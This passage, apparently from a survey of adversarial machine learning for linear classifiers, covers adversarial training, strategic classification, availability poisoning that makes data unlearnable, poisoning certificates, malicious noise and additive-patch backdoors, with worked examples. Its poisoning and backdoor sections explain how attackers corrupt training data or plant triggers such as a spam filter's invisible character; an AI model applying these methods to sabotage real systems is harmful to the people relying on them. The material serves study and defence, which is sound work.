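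Adversarial training can sometimes protect a classifier without reducing its accuracy. If the attack acts mainly on features that the true rule ignores, a large enough training radius drives the weights on those features towards zero, and the robust error falls to the ordinary error. If the attack acts along the true weights, protection always reduces accuracy, and the learner has to find the one best training radius by trial on held-out data. Clarysse and colleagues' attack is an extreme case of the second kind, and with so few examples the best radius is zero.

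*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) follows the whole course of training, not only its end point. The learner uses stochastic gradient descent, with one step per example and no example reused. The inputs come from two normally distributed classes, and the attacks are bounded in ℓ2 norm. Each run is random, but as the dimension d grows, the robust loss concentrates around a fixed curve given by a system of differential equations. The result covers logistic regression and does not require tiny steps. Convergence in direction can take longer than anyone trains, so a prediction for a finite number of steps is more useful in practice than a limit. For now, such a prediction exists only for ℓ2 attacks.

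Sabelli's more detailed findings concern least squares, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. In this setting, adversarial training behaves like ordinary training with a step size and an ℓ2 penalty that both change automatically during training. No constant step size guarantees that every step brings the weights closer to the best robust ones, though a small enough constant step size gives the corresponding guarantee for ordinary least squares without noise. Nobody has shown the same for classification.

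### When overfitting is harmless

A classifier with more features than examples can usually fit every training label, including wrong ones. Statisticians call this benign overfitting if the classifier still does nearly as well as possible on new examples. Chen, Cao and Gu proved in 2021 that adversarial training can also produce benign overfitting. For two classes with light-tailed noise and some flipped labels, it fits all the flipped labels and still comes close to the best ordinary and robust errors, provided the attack radius is moderate.

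We can see what "moderate" has to mean by adding wrong labels to Clarysse and colleagues' model and switching to ℓ2 attacks. The example has 10,000 noise coordinates with σ = 1, a true margin of γ = 12, and 100 training examples, ten of them mislabelled. The maximum-margin classifier, which is also the limit of ℓ2 adversarial training, fits all 100 labels with a margin of about 12.7. This exceeds the true margin because the classifier also uses the noise to separate the training examples. The noise in a new example is unrelated to the training noise, so new examples lie only about 6.0 from the boundary on average, compared with 9.2 without the ten wrong labels.

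| ℓ2 attack radius r | Training examples fooled | New examples fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | practically none |
| 3 | none | 0.03% |
| 4.5 | none | 4% |
| 6 | none | about 50% |
| 9 | none | over 99.9% |

Every radius in the table is below both the true margin and the training margin. However, overfitting is harmless only while the radius stays well below the distance between new examples and the learned boundary, which a learner can estimate only from examples it did not train on.

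## From 2020: learning from people who adjust their own features

In adversarial training, the learner starts with clean examples and perturbs them itself, but a bank that scores loan applications may never see a clean example. Applicants who know the scoring rule adjust what they report, and the bank must score the adjusted applications and later use them to revise the rule. Each adjustment therefore changes both a test-time input and the training data for the next classifier, although the applicants are not trying to spoil the training. Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters gave this problem its standard formulation in 2016 and named it strategic classification.

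*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) studies a linear classifier that learns online, from one applicant at a time. In each round, the learner announces its current classifier. An applicant with true features z sees it and submits features x. The learner accepts or rejects the applicant based on x, then finds out whether the applicant was qualified (label +1) or not (label −1), and may update the classifier.

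Every applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses c per unit of distance moved, so nobody moves further than r = 1/c. An applicant who starts on the rejected side and can reach the boundary within that distance takes the shortest route to it. Everyone else submits z unchanged.

Moving never changes the label, even when r is larger than γ, because the label describes the applicant, not the submitted features. For example, memorising answers to interview questions doesn't make anyone better at the job. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies a different case, in which applicants' efforts can also make them more qualified.

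### The perceptron's mistake bound

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958, starts with w = 0 and adds yx to w whenever it misclassifies an input x with label y. It works like the robust version that Bhattacharjee and colleagues adapted from it, except that it uses each input unchanged.

Suppose every input has ℓ2 norm at most R, and some unit vector u separates the examples with margin γ. As in the robust version, each mistake raises u·w by at least γ. It also raises ‖w‖₂² by at most R², because y(w·x) is zero or negative when the classifier is wrong. The perceptron therefore makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, regardless of the number or order of the examples. Guarantees like this made online learners useful inside the agnostic algorithm for noisy labels.

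If someone moves every input by at most r in ℓ2, with r < γ, then u still separates the moved inputs with margin γ − r, and none of them is longer than R + r, so

number of mistakes ≤ ((R + r)/(γ − r))².

This holds whatever the motive for the moves, and even if they depend on the current w, because the proof uses only the lengths and margins of the inputs the learner receives.

For R = 1 and γ = 0.2, the bound is 25 mistakes when r = 0, 121 when r = 0.1, and 14,161 when r = 0.19. Nearly all of the increase comes from the denominator, and at r = γ there is no bound.

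### Mistakes without end

Ahmadi and colleagues show that the perceptron can fail completely beyond that point. In their example, r is 0.5. Applicant A has true features (−1, 0) and is unqualified, B has (0, −1) and is qualified, and C has (−0.5, −1) and is unqualified. A arrives first, then B and C alternate forever.

| Applicant | Current w | Submitted features | Decision | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
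| A | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | accept, wrong | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | accept, right | (1, 0) |
| C | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | accept, wrong | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, 1) | (0, −1) | reject, wrong | (1, 0) |
| C | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | accept, wrong | (1, 1) |

C starts 0.5 from the boundary and moves exactly onto B, so the learner receives the same features with opposite labels, and each update undoes the one before. B can't move far enough to avoid being wrongly rejected, since the boundary for w = (1, 1) is about 0.71 away.

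The condition r < γ fails because the largest margin of any boundary through the origin on the three true inputs is 1/√17 ≈ 0.24, about half of r. The classifier with weights (1, 0.5) is still perfect, because B is 0.45 from the boundary and can cross it, while A and C are 0.89 away and can't.

### Why an applicant is easier to handle than an adversary

An adversary who wants to cause errors of any kind pushes the two classes towards each other, so no linear classifier can be perfect once r reaches γ. Applicants who want to be accepted all push in the same direction. Only the unqualified ones behave like adversaries, because the qualified ones are trying to help the classifier reach the right answer.

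The learner can exploit this by raising the bar. By the dual-norm formula, an applicant can raise w·z by at most r‖w‖∗. If the learner accepts only when

w·x ≥ r‖w‖∗,

the applicants who can get in are exactly those with w·z ≥ 0. After everyone has moved, the classifier with the raised threshold gives the same answers that sgn(w·z) would give on the true features. This holds for every r and every norm. Against an adversary, the error under attack equals the margin error, whereas here it equals the ordinary error of the unraised classifier. A qualified applicant near the boundary pays for this, because they now have to game the system to get what they deserve.

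*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) puts both kinds of behaviour into one model. Each person has a number that gives the direction and strength of their preference. The number may be negative. For example, in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, some people without paid leave preferred not to qualify for a test. In the adversarial case, everyone wants the opposite of their true label.

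For linear classifiers, people's preferences don't change the number of examples a learner needs in the worst case. If the same norm measures the effort of changing features for everyone, the relevant VC dimension is d + 1, as Cullina and colleagues found for adversaries. If each person has their own norm, the VC dimension can be infinite even with two features.

Preferences do affect the computation, even when the training data are unaltered and a perfect classifier exists. Let rᵢ be the distance person i would move for acceptance, counted as negative if they want rejection. A perfect classifier needs w·zᵢ + b + rᵢ‖w‖∗ to be at least zero for the qualified and below zero for the unqualified. When rᵢ is positive, the condition for the unqualified is convex but the condition for the qualified isn't. If every unqualified person's rᵢ is at least as large as every qualified person's, as it is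 with adversaries or equally eager applicants, the learner can pick a value between the two groups and absorb it into the offset, which makes all the conditions convex. Sundaram and colleagues prove that the problem is then solvable in polynomial time, and that minimising training error with arbitrary preferences is NP-hard.

### The strategic perceptron

Raising the bar tells the learner how to judge applicants, but it still has to learn w from features that may have moved. For ℓ2 costs, Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm accepts everyone until its first mistake, which gives it a nonzero w, and from then on accepts when w·x/‖w‖₂ ≥ r. Anyone who moves ends up exactly on this threshold. That leaves three kinds of mistake:

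- A qualified applicant whom the learner rejects has not moved, since moving would not have helped. The learner adds x to w as usual.
- An unqualified applicant who lands beyond the threshold has not moved either. The learner subtracts x.
- An unqualified applicant exactly on the threshold has probably moved, by an unknown distance of up to r. The learner pulls x back by the full r, to the surrogate point x − r w/‖w‖₂, and subtracts that.

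The pull-back may overshoot the true features, but only in a harmless direction. As long as u·w ≥ 0, moving a point against w can't raise u·x, so the surrogate of an unqualified applicant stays at least γ on the correct side of the true boundary. Each update then raises u·w by at least γ, so u·w stays positive for the next round. The surrogate also satisfies w·x = 0, so the perceptron's limit on the growth of ‖w‖₂ still applies.

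Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm makes at most ((R + r)/γ)² mistakes. For R = 1, γ = 0.2 and r = 0.19, this bound is 35, compared with 14,161 for the ordinary perceptron, and it stays finite when r exceeds γ. The r in the numerator is unnecessary. The surrogate is the point on the plane w·x = 0 closest to z, and since this plane passes through the origin, the surrogate is never longer than z. The classical bound of (R/γ)², here 25, therefore holds for every r. On the three applicants above, the algorithm makes only one mistake, on A.

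With ℓ1 costs, each feature has its own price, and an applicant changes only the one that gives the most score for the money. This causes two problems. If several features are equally attractive, the learner can't tell which one the applicant changed. And if the current classifier gives a negative weight to a feature that really counts in an applicant's favour, applicants lower it, and the pull-back pushes the surrogate towards the wrong side of the true boundary. The algorithm breaks ties by adding a tiny amount to one weight, and resets negative weights to zero after each update. This requires the true classifier to have no negative weights, which is reasonable when more of each feature is better. The bound becomes

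(1 + (d + 1)(R + r)²)/γ²,

where r is the largest distance anyone would move along a single feature and γ is still the ℓ2 margin. For ten features, R = 1, γ = 0.2 and r = 0.1, it comes to about 358.

In the ℓ2 case, the learner doesn't need to know r. If its guess for r is right, nobody submits features strictly between w·x = 0 and the threshold, so an applicant in that gap means the guess is too high. Too many mistakes mean it is too low. The learner can therefore find a good enough value by binary search, which increases the mistake bound by a factor of order log(R/γ).

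An offset b makes learning harder. The usual method appends a constant 1 to every input and treats b as one more weight, but applicants can't change that constant, so their moves no longer follow the extended weight vector. Ahmadi and colleagues instead search for a point near the true boundary to use as the origin, which raises the bound to order (R/γ)³.

### Other norms, and applicants who stay put

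*Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) extends the surrogate points to general norms and lets the perceptron learn the offset directly. It also proposes a learner that refits a maximum-margin classifier to all the surrogates after every round. The table gives the paper's conditions, with γ measured in the applicants' norm.

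| Learner | Norm | Finitely many mistakes if | Finitely many moves if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron with an offset | Any | γ > r | No guarantee |
| Perceptron through the origin | ℓ2 | γ > 0 | No guarantee |
| Perceptron with non-negative weights | Any ℓp | γ > 0 and the true weights are non-negative | No guarantee |
| Maximum margin | ℓp with 1 < p < ∞ | γ > 0 | γ > r |

The first row corresponds to the simple bound for shifted inputs and also has (γ − r)² in its denominator. Its condition is hard to avoid, because for every norm except ℓ2, Shen and colleagues construct data with γ ≤ r on which the perceptron through the origin has at least a one in three chance of making mistakes forever. ℓ2 is an exception because applicants move exactly along w, so u·w ≥ 0 is enough to make the pull-back safe.

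Each mistake by the maximum-margin learner adds a surrogate on the wrong side of its current boundary, which shrinks the largest achievable margin by at least a fixed factor. The true separator still achieves margin γ on the surrogates, so the largest margin can't fall below γ, and the learner makes only finitely many mistakes.

Its other advantage is that applicants eventually stop moving if γ > r. Under the maximum-margin classifier with its threshold raised by r, all qualified applicants are already past the threshold, so they have no reason to move. If applicants also arrive at random from a fixed distribution, the learner converges to this classifier.

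When γ < r, some applicants may have to keep moving even though the learner makes no mistakes. Suppose that (0, 1) and (−2, 1) are qualified, (−2, −1) is not, and r = √2 in ℓ2. The best boundary is horizontal, with γ = 1. A learner that sees (0, 1) and (−2, −1) first chooses a diagonal boundary. The applicant at (−2, 1) then moves to (−1, 2) every time, and nothing the learner observes leads it to change the boundary. In tests on synthetic and lending-platform data, the maximum-margin learner generally had the fewest mistakes and the fewest moves.

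### When some labels are wrong

A single bad example can make the strategic perceptron go on making mistakes forever. Ahmadi and colleagues give a sequence in which this happens even though the classifier (1, 0) is wrong only about the first applicant, who never returns. The first update turns w away from the true direction, so u·w is negative, and the pull-back then wrongly moves an unqualified applicant from −1 to +3 on the only feature that matters. They left open whether some algorithm could limit its mistakes by the hinge loss of the best separator on the true features. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) gives a bound of this kind, using rounds in which the learner gets full information. One way to get such a round is to accept everyone, since nobody then has a reason to move.

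Balcan and Beyhaghi (2025), in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron*, take a different approach, for settings where each label requires an expert's time. Their learner uses the raised threshold but asks for labels only among applicants whom it has just rejected and who were close to the boundary w·x = 0. Rejected applicants have not moved, so no surrogates are needed. If a rejected applicant turns out to be qualified, the learner scales x to length 1 and reflects w:

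w ← w − 2(w·x)x.

(The paper prints a plus sign, which would turn w the wrong way.) Ignoring wrongly accepted applicants loses nothing, because in the paper's model each one has an equally likely mirror image on the rejected side that carries the same information.

The learner needs about d ln(1/ε) labels, up to further logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best classifier's error, and it makes about that many extra mistakes. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the leading term, but the learner must see more than a hundred times as many applicants.

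The assumptions are strong. True features must be uniformly distributed in a ball, or have nearly uniform directions, the separator must pass through the origin, and the learner must know the ℓ2 cost. The share of wrong labels must be smaller than ε by a logarithmic factor, so if 5% of labels are wrong, the guarantee allows an excess error of more than 5%. Balcan and Beyhaghi say they resolve Ahmadi and colleagues' open problem about noise, but that problem concerned arbitrary sequences of applicants, and the 2023 bound comes closer to answering it. Learning only from rejections suits hiring better than lending, because someone can reread a rejected job application, but a bank rarely finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

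For a finite list of n classifiers and arbitrary wrong labels, *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that a learner can keep its expected excess mistakes over T rounds to order √(T log n), the best possible rate even when nobody adjusts their features. The learner has to be improper, meaning that it isn't restricted to choosing a classifier from the list in each round. For 10,000 rounds and 1,000 classifiers, ignoring constants, the improper learner makes about 260 excess mistakes and a proper one makes at least 1,260.

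## From 2021: small changes to training features that spoil the classifier

Applicants in strategic classification alter the learner's training data only to get accepted, but an adversary can also alter it to ruin the classifier. Suppose the adversary may shift each training input by at most r but leaves the labels and test inputs unchanged. Researchers call these delusive attacks, availability attacks or unlearnable examples. The last name comes from a protective use, in which people add the shifts to photographs they post online so that a company that collects the photographs without permission can't train a useful model on them.

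Earlier attacks inserted new training points instead of shifting existing ones. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used gradient ascent to search for the position where an extra point would do the most damage. No norm limited where the point could go. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single point could raise an SVM's error on MNIST digits to between 15% and 20%. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes classifiers as natural targets if they retrain on data collected during use.

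### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) analyses shifts that leave the labels unchanged, for two equally common, normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ. Here μ = (1, a, …, a) has one strong feature and d weak ones. We use a = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, as in one of the paper's plots.

If the adversary moves the class means to m and −m, a learner with plenty of data ends up with the weights m. On a clean example, its score has mean m·μ and standard deviation ‖m‖₂, so

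clean error = Φ(−m·μ/‖m‖₂).

An ℓ∞ adversary with r above 0.01 can reverse the sign of every weak feature's mean. With r = 0.02, it subtracts 0.02 from each weak feature in the positive examples and adds 0.02 in the negative ones, which gives m = (1, −0.01, …, −0.01). On clean data, each reversed feature lowers the average score by 0.0001. The strong feature contributes 1, so 10,000 reversed features cancel it.

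The same adversary can instead push the weak features the other way, which triples their means to 0.03. The learner then relies on them too much.

| Training data | Training | d = 1,000 | d = 10,000 | d = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary | 14.7% | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Weak features reversed | Ordinary | 19.5% | 50% | 91% |
| Weak features reversed | Adversarial | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
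| Weak features tripled | Ordinary | 17.3% | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| Weak features tripled | Adversarial | 14.7% | 7.9% | 1.3% |

All figures are error rates on clean test data. Tripling raises the error only slightly, by at most about 3.5 percentage points for any d, because the weak features still indicate the correct class.

For the adversarial rows, the best robust linear classifier shrinks each coordinate of the mean by r. This removes all the weak features on the reversed data and brings them back to 0.01 on the tripled data.

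It is debatable whether the labels are still correct after the reversal. With 40,000 weak features, the reversal puts 91% of the training examples on the wrong side of the best clean classifier. The labels of those examples are still correct only if the strong feature alone decides the label, as it might for a person who can't see the weak ones. The classes overlap, so there is no γ we could use to settle the question.

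### A true margin does not prevent the damage

Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, and 10,000 other coordinates are standard normal noise. The true rule uses only the first coordinate and has margin γ = 1. The adversary adds 0.1 to every noise coordinate of the positive training examples and subtracts 0.1 from those of the negative ones. This shift is a tenth of the ℓ∞ margin and runs parallel to the true boundary, so it changes no label.

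A learner that averages yx over many examples gets the weights (1, 0.1, …, 0.1). On a clean example, the first coordinate moves the score by 1 in the right direction, and the noise adds a normal variable with standard deviation 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. The classifier is therefore wrong 46% of the time. A maximum-margin classifier trained on 1,000 of these examples does about as badly.

The added pattern is a shortcut that predicts the label in the training data but is missing from clean inputs. Although γ limits which shifts can change a label, it puts no comparable limit on how much a label-preserving shift can mislead the learner.

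### Why adversarial training defends

Tao and colleagues prove that adversarial training on the altered data also controls the error on clean data. Let x be a clean input and x̂ its altered copy. They are at most r apart, so x is one of the inputs that a test-time adversary could substitute for x̂. If a classifier gets x wrong, some allowed perturbation of x̂ therefore makes it wrong, and x̂ counts towards the robust error. Averaging over all examples gives

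clean error ≤ robust error at radius r on the altered data.

The argument works for every norm and classifier, and for losses other than the count of errors. For a linear classifier, the right-hand side equals the margin error on the altered data, which the learner can estimate without any clean examples. The bound can be close. On the reversed data above, it is 16.4%, and the clean error is 15.9%.

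The inequality covers only inputs whose altered copies are in the data. It applies to new inputs if it holds for the whole distribution, so the learner still needs enough examples for its robust training error to carry over to new inputs. In the earlier two-point example, a robust learner still misclassified the test input (−1, 8) because the training set contained no copy of any similar input.

The bound is useful only if some classifier makes the right-hand side small. Any perturbation of x̂ of size at most r lies within 2r of x, so a classifier that is robust to attacks of radius 2r on the clean data is also robust to attacks of radius r on the altered data. If the true rule has margin γ, zero robust error on the altered data is possible whenever r is below γ/2.

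When r is between γ/2 and γ, adversarial training can do more harm than the attack. Take the points (2, 1) and (−2, −1), with ℓ2 margin 2.24, and an adversary with r = 1.5 who moves both straight towards the boundary, leaving each 0.74 from it. Ordinary training still finds the correct direction from the moved points. Adversarial training with radius 1.5 can't give either point a positive worst-case score, so the robust loss is lowest at w = 0, and the classifier gives every input the same answer. Once r reaches γ, the adversary can move both points to the origin, and then no learner can recover the rule.

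### What the defence costs

Even when the defence works, it discards information. On the reversed data with 40,000 weak features, adversarial training reduces the error from 91% to 15.9%, but a learner with clean data would get 1.3%.

Tao and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 against six attacks that could change each pixel value in the training images by up to 8/255. A neural network trained in the ordinary way reached 94.6% accuracy when the training data were clean and between 9% and 61% when they had been altered. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the altered data to between 83% and 87%. It reached only 85.2% on clean data, however, so using it when nobody has attacked lowers accuracy by more than nine percentage points. Training with random noise of the same size instead left accuracy below 30% for five of the six attacks.

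The learner also has to guess r. If the guess is too low, the inequality no longer applies, and if it is too high, the learner loses accuracy unnecessarily. In tests with ℓ2 shifts of up to 0.5, the best training radius was between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack. Radii below the true one can work because real attacks don't move every example to the worst place for the learner. Tao and colleagues also recommend adding clean examples when they are available, which raised accuracy under both ordinary and adversarial training.

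### Perturbations that a linear model can read

Feng, Cai and Zhou showed in 2019 that shifting training features without changing the labels can ruin neural networks. Their method searched for the shifts that would make the trained network perform worst on clean data. This took over five days of computing for CIFAR-10 in Tao and colleagues' comparison. Later methods used quite different objectives, and some made the training data easier to fit.

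Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that the perturbations these methods produce are linearly separable by label, or nearly so. They took five sets of perturbations from several attacks on CIFAR-10 and trained a linear model on each set to predict an image's label from its perturbation alone. The model fitted 100% of the labels for four of the sets and 91.5% for the other. A linear model trained on the images themselves fitted only 49.9%.

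High dimension alone doesn't explain this. Random vectors with random two-class labels are usually separable only up to about 2d examples, which is roughly 6,000 for these images, but the training set has 50,000.

Yu and colleagues tested whether linear separability is enough for an attack to work by generating random patterns that were clustered by class and unrelated to the images. They scaled each pattern to an ℓ2 length of at most about 1.3, which averages 6/255 per pixel value. A network trained on the altered images classified 13.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.7% after clean training and 10% for guessing. The patterns took under three seconds to generate.

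*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) designs the perturbations with a linear classifier and no neural network. The aim is for the linear classifier to be able to predict the label from the perturbation, and for the rest of the image to give it as little evidence of the label as possible. With each pixel value limited to a change of 8/255, computing the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took about 40 seconds, compared with 27 minutes to 15 hours for earlier methods that used neural networks. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard network, on clean test images.

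| Data set | Trained on clean images | Trained on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.6% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.7% | 2.1% |
| 100 classes of ImageNet | 66.0% | 2.3% |

Four other networks did similarly badly on the altered images, reaching at most 28% accuracy. An adversary therefore doesn't need to know which network the learner will use.

Liu and colleagues argue that such attacks work by making networks behave more like linear models. They point to the trained networks' increased vulnerability to the fast gradient sign method, but this evidence is indirect because a network can be easy to attack for other reasons. In a more direct test, the perturbations were moved onto different images. Networks trained on Liu and colleagues' data gave the perturbation's label about 96% of the time. The figure was only about 18% for an older attack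 designed to survive adversarial training, so a simple pattern that works on any image can't fully explain every method.

Adversarial training recovers most of the lost accuracy here too. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images for four training radii.

| Training radius | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training images | 88.3% | 86.4% | 80.6% | 60.2% |
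| Altered training images | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.3% | 58.2% |

The best radius was half the adversary's. Heavy JPEG compression, which costs almost nothing, restored accuracy to 77%.

A larger weakness for anyone who wants to protect their photographs is that the attack has to cover nearly the whole training set. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, a network trained on those alone reached 88.6% accuracy, and adding the altered 60% made almost no difference. The network learns very little from the altered images, which protects them in a sense, but it can still learn from everyone else's. Similarly, when Yu and colleagues altered a single class, the network recognised 2.7% of that class and 94.7% of the others.

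*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) aims to overcome this weakness and provide the formal guarantee that earlier methods lack. It does so by raising the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could have on the data. The margin does limit this approach, because the true rule still classifies every example correctly after shifts shorter than its margin γ, so the Bayes error of the altered data stays at zero.

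### Proving a bound on the damage

Experiments show only what known attacks can do, whereas a poisoning certificate proves that no allowed change to the training data would alter a given prediction. For a linear classifier, the corresponding certificate for test-time attacks takes one division to compute. A poisoning certificate is harder to compute because each change to the training data can produce a different classifier, so the proof has to cover the outcomes of infinitely many training runs.

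Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, do this for kernel SVMs. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of its training examples, so both training and prediction depend on the inputs only through inner products xᵢ·xⱼ or a kernel that replaces them. If the adversary may move two different inputs by up to r in ℓ∞, Hölder's inequality limits the change in their inner product to

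r‖xᵢ‖₁ + r‖xⱼ‖₁ + r²d.

For (2, 1) and (−2, −1) with r = 0.1, the inner product is −5 and can change by at most 0.62.

The certificate then finds the lowest score that the test input could receive from any SVM whose inner products lie within these limits, or the highest score if the input was classified as negative. Gosch and colleagues express the requirement that the SVM result from training as a list of conditions, some of which are either-or choices. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. If the worst score still has the original sign, the prediction is safe.

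The program has two such 0-or-1 variables for each labelled example, and solving it can take exponential time, so the method suits problems with few labels. Gosch and colleagues used 10 to 40 labelled examples per class. In one task, the classifier learned from 20 labelled scientific papers and sorted another 1,215 into two fields. The method certified some predictions even when the adversary could shift every labelled example. No certificate against arbitrary changes could do this, because an adversary who can replace all the labelled data can produce any classifier.

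The certificates are close to the best possible for small r and looser for large r. One reason for the looseness is that the program lets each inner product vary separately, while a real adversary must choose one position for each input, which fixes all of that input's inner products at once. The guarantee is exact for the SVM but extends to neural networks only if they are very wide, and then with high probability.

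Other certificates follow gradient descent step by step. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) keep an interval for each weight, containing every value an allowed attack could have given it so far. The method works for ordinary neural networks, but the intervals widen with each step and can become too wide to prove anything.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the widening by writing the whole training run as a single mixed-integer program. Solving it exactly gives both the worst possible attack and the best possible certificate. Every model tested was linear and was trained on 80 to 320 examples with at most 10 features.

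On a set of 100 training points, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour only if the adversary flipped at most five labels. For six or more flips, it still gave a valid bound, though perhaps not the tightest one. Earlier interval methods certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting tested. The exact formulation allows small feature shifts, but the reported experiments only change labels or replace whole examples. The proof holds for only one starting point and one order of the data.

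### Limiting the size of changes or the number of corrupted examples

A limit on how far each example can move is different from a limit on how many examples the adversary can corrupt. The inequality behind adversarial training fails if even one altered example lies further than r from its clean original, as Biggio and colleagues' inserted point might. A guarantee for a small fraction of corrupted examples does not cover an attack that shifts every example by an invisible amount. Sosnin and colleagues' formulations can combine the two limits, so that the adversary may alter at most n examples by at most r each. The shared budget from robust optimisation instead limits the total size of all the shifts.

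Measuring an attack by the number of corrupted examples leads to hard computational problems even for linear classifiers. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study the minimum number of labels an adversary must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the altered data and gives the adversary's chosen answer on one test input. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. In a set of thousands of handwritten digits, flipping two labels was enough for a particular 0 to be classified as a 4. The definition only requires that such a classifier exist, so a learner might still choose a different one.

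In the malicious noise model, the adversary replaces each training example, with a fixed probability, by an input and label of its choice. Kearns and Li showed in 1988 that no learner can guarantee an error of ε for every distribution if this probability is above ε/(1 + ε), which is about 1% for ε = 1%. Tolerating more requires assumptions about the clean data. Talwar showed in 2020 that if the clean examples have an ℓ2 margin γ and come from a mixture of well-behaved distributions, an ordinary SVM tolerates a fraction of corrupted examples of order γ.

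*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025) removes the dependence on γ under similar assumptions. The algorithm first weights the training examples so that the weighted data don't vary too much in any direction, which limits the combined influence of the corrupted examples. It then minimises the weighted hinge loss.

Suppose the resulting classifier misclassified a typical clean input. Many clean training examples would have nearly the same score as that input, and each would exert a pull of at least γ on the weights towards correcting the error. The corrupted examples could not balance this pull, so the hinge loss would not be at its minimum.

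Shen's algorithm provably tolerates a fraction of 1/2³², or about one example in 4.3 billion. This fraction doesn't shrink with the target error ε or the margin, which no earlier efficient algorithm had achieved. But Awasthi, Balcan and Long had already proved a tolerance of order ε for a common family of distributions, without requiring a margin. Ignoring constants, their fraction is larger for any realistic target error.

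Shen's conditions are also demanding. The data can come from at most 64 clusters, and for ε = 1% every clean example must lie at least 85/√d from the boundary, which is 85 times the largest standard deviation a cluster may have in any direction. With 784 features and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 10 trillion training examples. Shen did little to optimise the constants, but notes that this approach can't bring the tolerated fraction close to one half.

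## From 2021: backdoors made of an additive patch

A backdoor leaves a classifier accurate on ordinary inputs and makes it fail only when the adversary chooses. This makes it harder to notice than corrupted training examples planted to raise the classifier's error, which the learner can measure. For example, a spammer could add an invisible character to some spam emails and get them into a company's training data with the label "not spam". The filter learns to associate the character with harmless email. It still catches ordinary spam, but the spammer can get any message past it by adding the character. Unlike the shifts that make photographs unlearnable, this attack depends on wrong labels.

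### One vector at training time and at test time

Manoj and Blum analyse the case in which the adversary adds the same vector η, the patch, to inputs at training time and at test time. A true rule from a known class, such as the halfspaces, assigns the correct labels. The adversary knows this rule and the distribution of inputs. It picks a target label t, draws m examples whose true label is the opposite of t, adds η to each, labels them all t, and puts them into the training set. The learner then picks any classifier in the class that makes no errors on the combined data.

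The attack succeeds only if such a classifier exists and whichever one the learner picks will, with high probability, give the label t to nearly all new patched inputs whose true label is the opposite. This must hold for any number of clean examples. If there are many, the usual learning guarantees ensure that the classifier is also accurate on ordinary inputs.

The patch must not change the true label, since otherwise t might be the correct answer. A patch η is consistent if, for a random input x, the true rule gives x and x + η the same label with probability 1. It is fully consistent if the true rule gives them the same label for every possible x.

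Every patch shorter than γ is consistent, because every clean input lies at least γ from the true boundary. Such a patch is usually not fully consistent, since inputs outside the distribution may lie closer to the boundary. A patch parallel to the true boundary is fully consistent at any length.

### A worked example

Suppose the clean data are (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, and the true rule has weights (1, 0). Then γ = 1 in ℓ2. The adversary chooses the target label −1 and the patch (0, 0.5), so it plants the example (1, 0.5) with label −1. The table shows the weighted sum w·x for two classifiers.

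| Input | True label | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (1, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 0.5), the patched positive | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, 0.5), the patched negative | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The weights (1, −4) fit all three training labels but misclassify the patched positive. The two classifiers can't be distinguished by their predictions on clean inputs, which are identical. Their margins on the clean data do differ. The margin is 1 for (1, 0) but only 1/√17 ≈ 0.24 for (1, −4).

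The maximum-margin classifier for the clean data is (1, 0), and it labels the patched positive correctly. But the learner has only the contaminated data, and the maximum-margin classifier for those three points is (1, −4). Maximising the margin is therefore no defence unless the learner also knows that a margin of 0.24 is suspiciously small.

### Directions that the data never use

The attack in the example works because the clean data never use the second coordinate. Manoj and Blum prove that the same attack works whenever the clean inputs lie in an s-dimensional subspace and the classifier has d > s dimensions available. The patch can be any nonzero vector perpendicular to the subspace.

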